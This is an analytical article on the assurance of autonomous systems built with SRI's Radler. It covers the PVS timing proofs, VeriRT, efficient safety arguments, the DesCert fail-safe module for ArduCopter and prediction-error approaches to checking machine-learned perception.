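Shankar and colleagues write that Radler provides "a certified build system". In aviation, a certifier would expect tool qualification, which is documented evidence that a tool works correctly, as described in the standard DO-330. In the same report, they say they "did not take a serious stab at tool qualification" because the full process would be extremely costly. The term "certified" may go back to Shankar's 2014 talk, in which he aimed to certify that each running ROS configuration conforms to its architecture. That would mean checking each finished system, without requiring a certificate for the tool itself.

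Shankar's PVS proofs are about the model and do not cover the program that generates C++ from a RADL file. The PVS theory leaves the types for nodes, topics and data unspecified and describes a computation as a sequence of timestamped events. To apply the theorems to a real thermostat, an engineer needs separate evidence that the generated mailboxes behave like those in the model, that the compiler is correct, and that ROS and Linux meet the timing bounds.

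A small error in the glue code could produce a program that the theorem doesn't describe, even though the theorem is still true. Suppose the glue code stored readings in a ROS queue of 100 messages and gave the thermostat the oldest one in each cycle. With the thermometer running every 49 milliseconds and the thermostat every 51, the queue would fill in about two minutes. The thermostat would then act on readings about 5 seconds old, although the theorem limits their age to 52 milliseconds.

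The 2022 report lists test traces as evidence for the architecture's properties. Tests can expose an error like this one, but they cover only the runs that engineers try. Ruess and Shankar now describe the generation of RADL configurations as "correct-by-construction". A diagram in their slides includes the claim that these configurations exactly implement the architecture's information-flow policy, the rules about which components may communicate. The diagram carries the disclaimer "this is not an assurance case!" Even a proof of that claim would not cover when messages arrive.

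SRI's PVS2C tool translates executable PVS specifications into C. An engineer could use it to generate step functions from specifications already verified in PVS, which would leave only the glue code, ROS and Linux unproved.

*VeriRT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) brings proofs much closer to the machine with a framework for verifying real-time distributed programs written in C. The proof assistant Coq checks all the results. An engineer writes an abstract specification of what the program does and when, and sets time limits on the program's system calls and on the code between them. The engineer then proves that every run within those limits satisfies the specification.

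One example is a program that must send a message within a fixed time slot in every period. It reads the clock, calculates how long to sleep, sleeps and sends. Suppose these steps can add at most 3 milliseconds to the requested sleep, and the local clock is within 1 millisecond of true time. The program must then aim to send at least 4 milliseconds before the end of the slot, and the slot must be longer than 5 milliseconds. The proof fails if an arithmetic mistake in the sleep calculation could push the message outside its slot. The PVS theorems assume that Radler's glue code starts each node at the right time.

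Kim and colleagues extended the correctness proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, so that their guarantees also hold for the assembly code. They applied the framework to a clock synchronisation algorithm and to a simplified version of PALSware, middleware based on PALS.

VeriRT still depends on assumptions about the platform. Engineers must check the execution-time limits by measuring or analysing the compiled code, and validate the assumed behaviour of the clocks and the network. Radler needs the same kinds of evidence, but it also requires trust in the generator, the glue code and the compiler. Applying VeriRT to Radler would take substantial work, because CompCert compiles C, while Radler's step functions are in C++ and run on ROS.

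### The state of the software

Radler's repository has separate branches for ROS 1 and ROS 2, and the ROS 2 branch is now the default. SRI-CSL's installation instructions are for Ubuntu 20.04 and the Foxy release of ROS 2. Foxy reached end of life in June 2023, and standard support for Ubuntu 20.04 ended in 2025. Anyone building a new robot with Radler will probably have to port it to current releases or do without routine security updates.

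On 20 March 2025, the date of the latest change in the software catalogue, the repository had nine stars and six forks on GitHub, which suggests few outside users. Its examples include ArduPilot drones, the Raspberry Pi and an Android device.

Companies should also check the licence. The 2022 report describes it as "permissive", but the catalogue lists GPL-3.0, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release the source code under the same terms. ROS 2 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition. A manufacturer would need to find out whether the GPL also covers the glue code that Radler generates, since that code becomes part of the finished product.

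## The drone case study and the argument for safe autonomy

The timing proofs, the code and the platform each support only part of the claim that a system is safe. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use. Shankar wants engineers to favour designs that make this argument easy to check.

### Efficient arguments

Shankar and colleagues call an assurance case "efficient" if a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws by examining one step at a time, without testing or analysing the finished system. In *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Shankar describes such arguments as "fail-big, fail-easy", meaning that any mistake should be conspicuous and easy to find.

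The main example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force plane that caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, on 2 September 2006, 90 seconds after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed part of a duct that carried air at 470 °C close to a fuel tank. The manufacturer, BAE, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2004. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

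Shankar and colleagues argue that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from the simple rule that fuel and ignition must not meet outside the combustion chamber. With that rule, a reviewer only has to look for places where fuel could reach something hot. By the same rule, a designer should reject a hot duct beside a fuel tank, because no short argument could show that it is safe.

The same reasoning applies to software. To show that two programs cannot corrupt each other's memory, engineers could analyse every memory access in both and repeat the analysis after each change, or they could run the programs under a separation kernel and rely on a single claim about the kernel. That claim is harder to establish, but many projects can share the work. It is also easier to refute, because a kernel failure in any product is evidence against it. Radler's PVS theorems save work in a similar way,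 since one set of proofs applies to every system that keeps to its timing bounds.

This approach concentrates risk, because an undetected error in a shared kernel or code generator affects every system built on it. Efficiency is also still a matter of judgement. Shankar and colleagues propose measuring it by comparing certification costs, but do not yet have enough data.

### From the platform to the vehicle

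Shankar and colleagues build the assurance argument on the layers described earlier. The platform supports the logical architecture, and the resulting timing guarantees, together with the contracts, ensure that the controller behaves as required. They then combine that behaviour with assumptions about everything outside the controller to show that the whole system meets its requirements.

The Eight Variables Model organises these assumptions. It extends software engineer David Parnas's four-variable model, which covers the physical quantities that sensors measure (Monitored), the digital readings (Input), the controller's digital commands (Output) and the physical effects of the actuators (Controlled). Shankar adds the vehicle's position and other physical state (Pose), its surroundings (Environment), the operator's commands (Command) and the information shown to the operator (Display). Each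 assumption links some of these variables. For example, an assumption about sensor accuracy limits the difference between Monitored and Input.

Suppose a drone must land before its battery runs out. The controller has to order a landing soon after the battery reading falls below 20%. If the sensor can read 3 percentage points too high, and a descent from the maximum altitude uses at most 12% of a full charge, 5 points remain to cover delays and wind. If the drone still runs out of power after a prompt order to land, one of the outside assumptions was wrong, and investigators can use the model to identify which ones to examine.

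Proofs cannot establish these assumptions. Rushby (2012), in *HACMS Ground Team Integration*, writes that formal verification settles doubts about logic but leaves "epistemic doubts", such as whether a model of the environment is accurate. For example, the battery argument can be logically valid and still fail if the wind is stronger than assumed.

### A fail-safe module for a drone

Shankar and colleagues tried this approach in DesCert, a project in DARPA's Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme. They used ArduCopter, the rotorcraft version of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. ArduCopter already had basic fail-safe functions in its main control loop. The team wrote a separate Advanced Fail Safe module to run on a companion computer connected to the flight computer.

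The planned mission was a surveillance flight through six waypoints and back to the launch site, without a remote pilot. Of six objectives, the team ranked staying inside the permitted zone first, avoiding a crash second, and completing the mission fifth.

The module responds to six failures, three of which are breaches of a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted zone:

| Priority | Failure | Response |
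|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low battery | Return to launch, or land immediately if the charge is below a second, lower threshold |
| 2 | No GPS signal for 3 seconds | Hover for 5 seconds. If GPS does not return, fly to the last completed waypoint on inertial sensors and land |
| 3 | Altitude, range or polygon geofence breach | Try to get back inside the limit within 5 seconds, otherwise land |
| 4 | No signal from the ground station for 3 seconds | Fly to a preset rally point, hover and try to reconnect for 5 seconds. Return to launch if this fails, or if there have been three disruptions |

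The team then rewrote these rules in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that software can analyse. The work exposed gaps in the original plan. A drone with a low battery was supposed to return to launch, but it needs GPS to find the way. The team added a state in which a drone with a low battery and no GPS lands immediately. The plan also gave all three geofence breaches the same priority, so two programmers could have handled a double breach differently. The final version has 19 states and ranks altitude breaches first, then polygon breaches, then range breaches.

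The CLEAR version also has problems. The plan calls for the drone to hover for 5 seconds after 3 seconds without GPS, but the CLEAR requirement ends the hover once GPS "has been 'Lost' for 5 seconds". Unless that timer restarts when the hover begins, the drone hovers for only 2 seconds.

The formula printed for the distance between two points is also wrong. It subtracts the squares of the coordinates instead of squaring their differences:

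√((x₁² − x₂²) + (y₁² − y₂²) + (z₁² − z₂²))

For a drone at (30, 40, 0) and a rally point at (50, 0, 0), the printed formula gives a distance of zero, although they are about 45 metres apart. One requirement uses this distance to decide whether the drone has reached its rally point, so software that followed the formula could stop well short of it. The same requirement gives its threshold in feet, while the mission plan uses metres. The error in the formula may be only a misprint. A reviewer can find both problems by reading a single requirement, as an efficient argument is supposed to allow.

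### Nodes, topics and the safety monitor

The module's RADL description has two nodes. The gateway node collects the battery level, GPS data, geofence events and ground-station signals from the flight computer and publishes them. The function node reads this data every 100 milliseconds, chooses a response and publishes commands such as a change of flight mode. The gateway passes the commands to the flight computer.

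If the gateway also ran every 100 milliseconds and messages between the nodes took at most 5 milliseconds, an event would produce a command at the gateway within about 0.31 seconds. That is much shorter than the 3-second and 5-second timers in the recovery rules, so this application does not need especially tight timing bounds from Radler.

The bounds also extend only as far as the gateway. Its link to the flight computer uses MAVLink, a drone communication protocol that does not guarantee delivery, and the gateway may have to repeat a command until the flight computer acknowledges it. The argument for a timely response therefore needs a separate bound on that link.

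Shankar and colleagues put the module on its own computer so that it would fail independently of the flight computer. The separation protects it from a crash in the main control loop, but the module still gets its data from the flight computer and depends on it to carry out commands. If the flight computer reports 60% charge when the battery is at 10%, the module takes no action.

The team also planned a safety monitor that would only observe, using BeepBeep 3, a Java program that processes streams of events, to check that every failure triggers the right recovery action. The report is inconsistent about how far this work got. One chapter describes the monitor as an added Radler node, but in another the team is still evaluating Java monitoring tools, and the module's architecture diagram shows only the gateway and function nodes. A type-checking tool from the University of Washington found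 errors in BeepBeep 3, including a function that could return an empty value despite being declared never to do so.

### What the team checked

Shankar and colleagues used Sally, a model checker from SRI, to verify four properties of the requirements:

- If the battery is below a threshold, the module is not in its normal state.
- If the number of GPS losses exceeds the maximum, the module is not in its normal state.
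- If the number of communication disruptions exceeds three, the module is not in its normal state.
- In nominal operation, the module adopts the state that the ground station sends.

The first three properties are weak. A module that responded to a critically low battery by hovering until the drone fell would satisfy the first, because hovering is not the normal state. The rules also call for action at the third communication disruption, but the corresponding property applies only from the fourth, so a mistake about the third could go unnoticed.

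Each of the four checks covered one set of requirements on its own. None tested the priorities between failures, which had caused most of the difficulty in writing the requirements, and none covered the geofences.

A separate analysis with the Z3 solver checked for general defects and found no contradictions or "mode thrashing" (rapid switching between states). It reported missing cases, such as no command for a drone with GPS and 51% charge. The team explained that this is normal flight, which another set of requirements covers. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the tool could not confirm that the sets are complete when combined.

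Honeywell's tools also generated tests from the requirements. With thresholds of 20% and 50%, for example, the tests included battery charges of 19.99% and 20.01% with GPS available. The drone should land immediately in the first case and return to launch in the second. For the battery requirements, the tools reported 64.642% coverage, which measures how much of the requirements model the tests exercise, not how many tests the software passed.

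The evidence for the architecture is more general. The team cites the PVS proofs for message order, loss and age. It also states that latencies, periods and execution times always match the RADL file because Radler checks them at run time. These checks can report a late message but cannot make it arrive on time.

The study used ArduPilot's software-in-the-loop simulator, which runs the autopilot's code with a simulated vehicle. Shankar and colleagues chose it partly to avoid integrating hardware. The simulator can show whether the recovery logic works with the real flight software, but not whether the companion computer meets its deadlines under load in the air.

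The team calls this phase "largely exploratory" and acknowledges several gaps. Only one of its many tools, a Honeywell tool, had been through tool qualification. Nobody had certified that the translation from CLEAR to Sally was correct. Sally could check only invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state, so it could not prove that a drone ordered to land eventually does so. The most important gap is that the team applied its code-analysis tools to isolated examples and did not systematically produce evidence about the module's source code. The argument relies on the step functions' contracts, and the study provides little evidence that the code satisfies them.

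### Other vehicles and DARPA's HACMS programme

Shankar and colleagues also list example applications for the AR.Drone, a small consumer quadcopter. Radler's early development overlapped with DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. According to DARPA's *HACMS* page, the programme aimed to generate vehicle software together with proofs that a computer could check. Rushby reports that SRI integrated the code for the programme's ground vehicles, which were the Landshark robot and a Cadillac.

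After the Landshark, Shankar planned to apply RADL to an American-built car. He did not name the DARPA programme that supported the work. HACMS is a likely source of the funding, but neither DARPA's page nor Rushby's slides mention Radler.

### When the sensors rely on machine learning

The drone module works from simple inputs such as a battery level or the presence of a GPS signal, but a self-driving car has to act on the output of a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Radler can limit the age of that output, but even recent output is wrong if the network missed a pedestrian.

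In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) address this problem in a separate proposal that does not mention Radler. They divide an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the world, and action, which uses the model to decide what to do. Conventional software can check the actions, for example by testing whether a planned path keeps a safe distance from every object in the model, but it is harder to show that the model is good enough.

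The argument for safe autonomy requires the model to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe according to the model must also be safe in the real world. The reverse need not hold, so the model may include a pedestrian who does not exist, which makes the car more cautious, but it must not omit a real one.

It would be simpler to give the safety monitor its own sensors and a model built by conventional software. Jha and colleagues support this for last-second protection, such as emergency braking. For checking longer plans, they expect such a model to be less accurate than the main one and to cause false alarms. If the monitor used machine learning to match the main model's accuracy, it would need the same assurance as the main system. They therefore prefer a monitor that uses the main model or builds its own from much the same sensors, and focus on making that model accurate.

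Their example of poor perception is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or some other or unknown object. Each change discarded the history of her movement, so the software never correctly predicted her path. Faster messages would not have helped, because the software already had several seconds of data and failed to combine them.

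### Using prediction errors

Jha and colleagues propose to reverse the usual flow of information. The car uses its model to predict what each sensor's software will report next, and the sensor returns the difference between the prediction and its actual result. They compare this to a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements. In its simplest form, the filter updates an estimate as follows:

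new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the prediction is more reliable than the sensor. With K at 0.2, a predicted distance of 20 metres to a cyclist and a measured distance of 21 metres give a new estimate of 20.2 metres. A single odd measurement therefore cannot erase the information the car has already gathered. The proposal extends this idea from positions and speeds to the types and intentions of objects.

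Small errors suggest that the model is accurate. A large error is a "surprise", and a second, slower level of software looks for its cause. If one sensor disagrees with the others, the car can ignore it for a few frames. If the sun is dazzling the cameras, the car can move into the shade of a truck. If many sensors disagree with the model, the model is probably wrong and the car has to revise or rebuild it.

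When a truck blocks the view, the second level can also add to the model a "ghost" vehicle behind the truck, so that the car does not commit to a manoeuvre that would be dangerous if a real vehicle were there.

The main weakness is that perception and prediction can share the same mistake. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot detect red cars. It neither detects them nor includes them in the model it uses for prediction, so the prediction error stays small until a collision. They would look for such systematic faults by comparing the system's model with a known simulated world over a few million miles of driving. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles they cite for proving safety by road testing alone, because the simulation does not have to find every rare event. But it can reveal only faults that its scenarios and images trigger,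 so a system that recognises simulated red cars may still miss real ones in evening light.

Another doubtful step in the argument is Jha and colleagues' claim that the second level's reasoning can only make the model more cautious. This is true of ghost vehicles, but in another of their examples a camera detects a bicycle on a motorway, and the second level infers from the traffic rules that it must be a picture painted on a van. If someone really is cycling there illegally, the system has replaced a vulnerable cyclist with a van in its model, and the planner may plan for the wrong speed and movements. An assurance case would have to show that such corrections are safe.

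Jha and colleagues describe the paper as "purely conceptual", with no mathematics or case study. In *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, Rushby (2021) still described his talk on the joint work as focused on "theory/speculation about assurance". The DesCert study at least produced requirements, models and an architecture that a reviewer can inspect. Comparable evidence for learned perception would have to include measurements of how often a dangerously wrong model produces no surprise.
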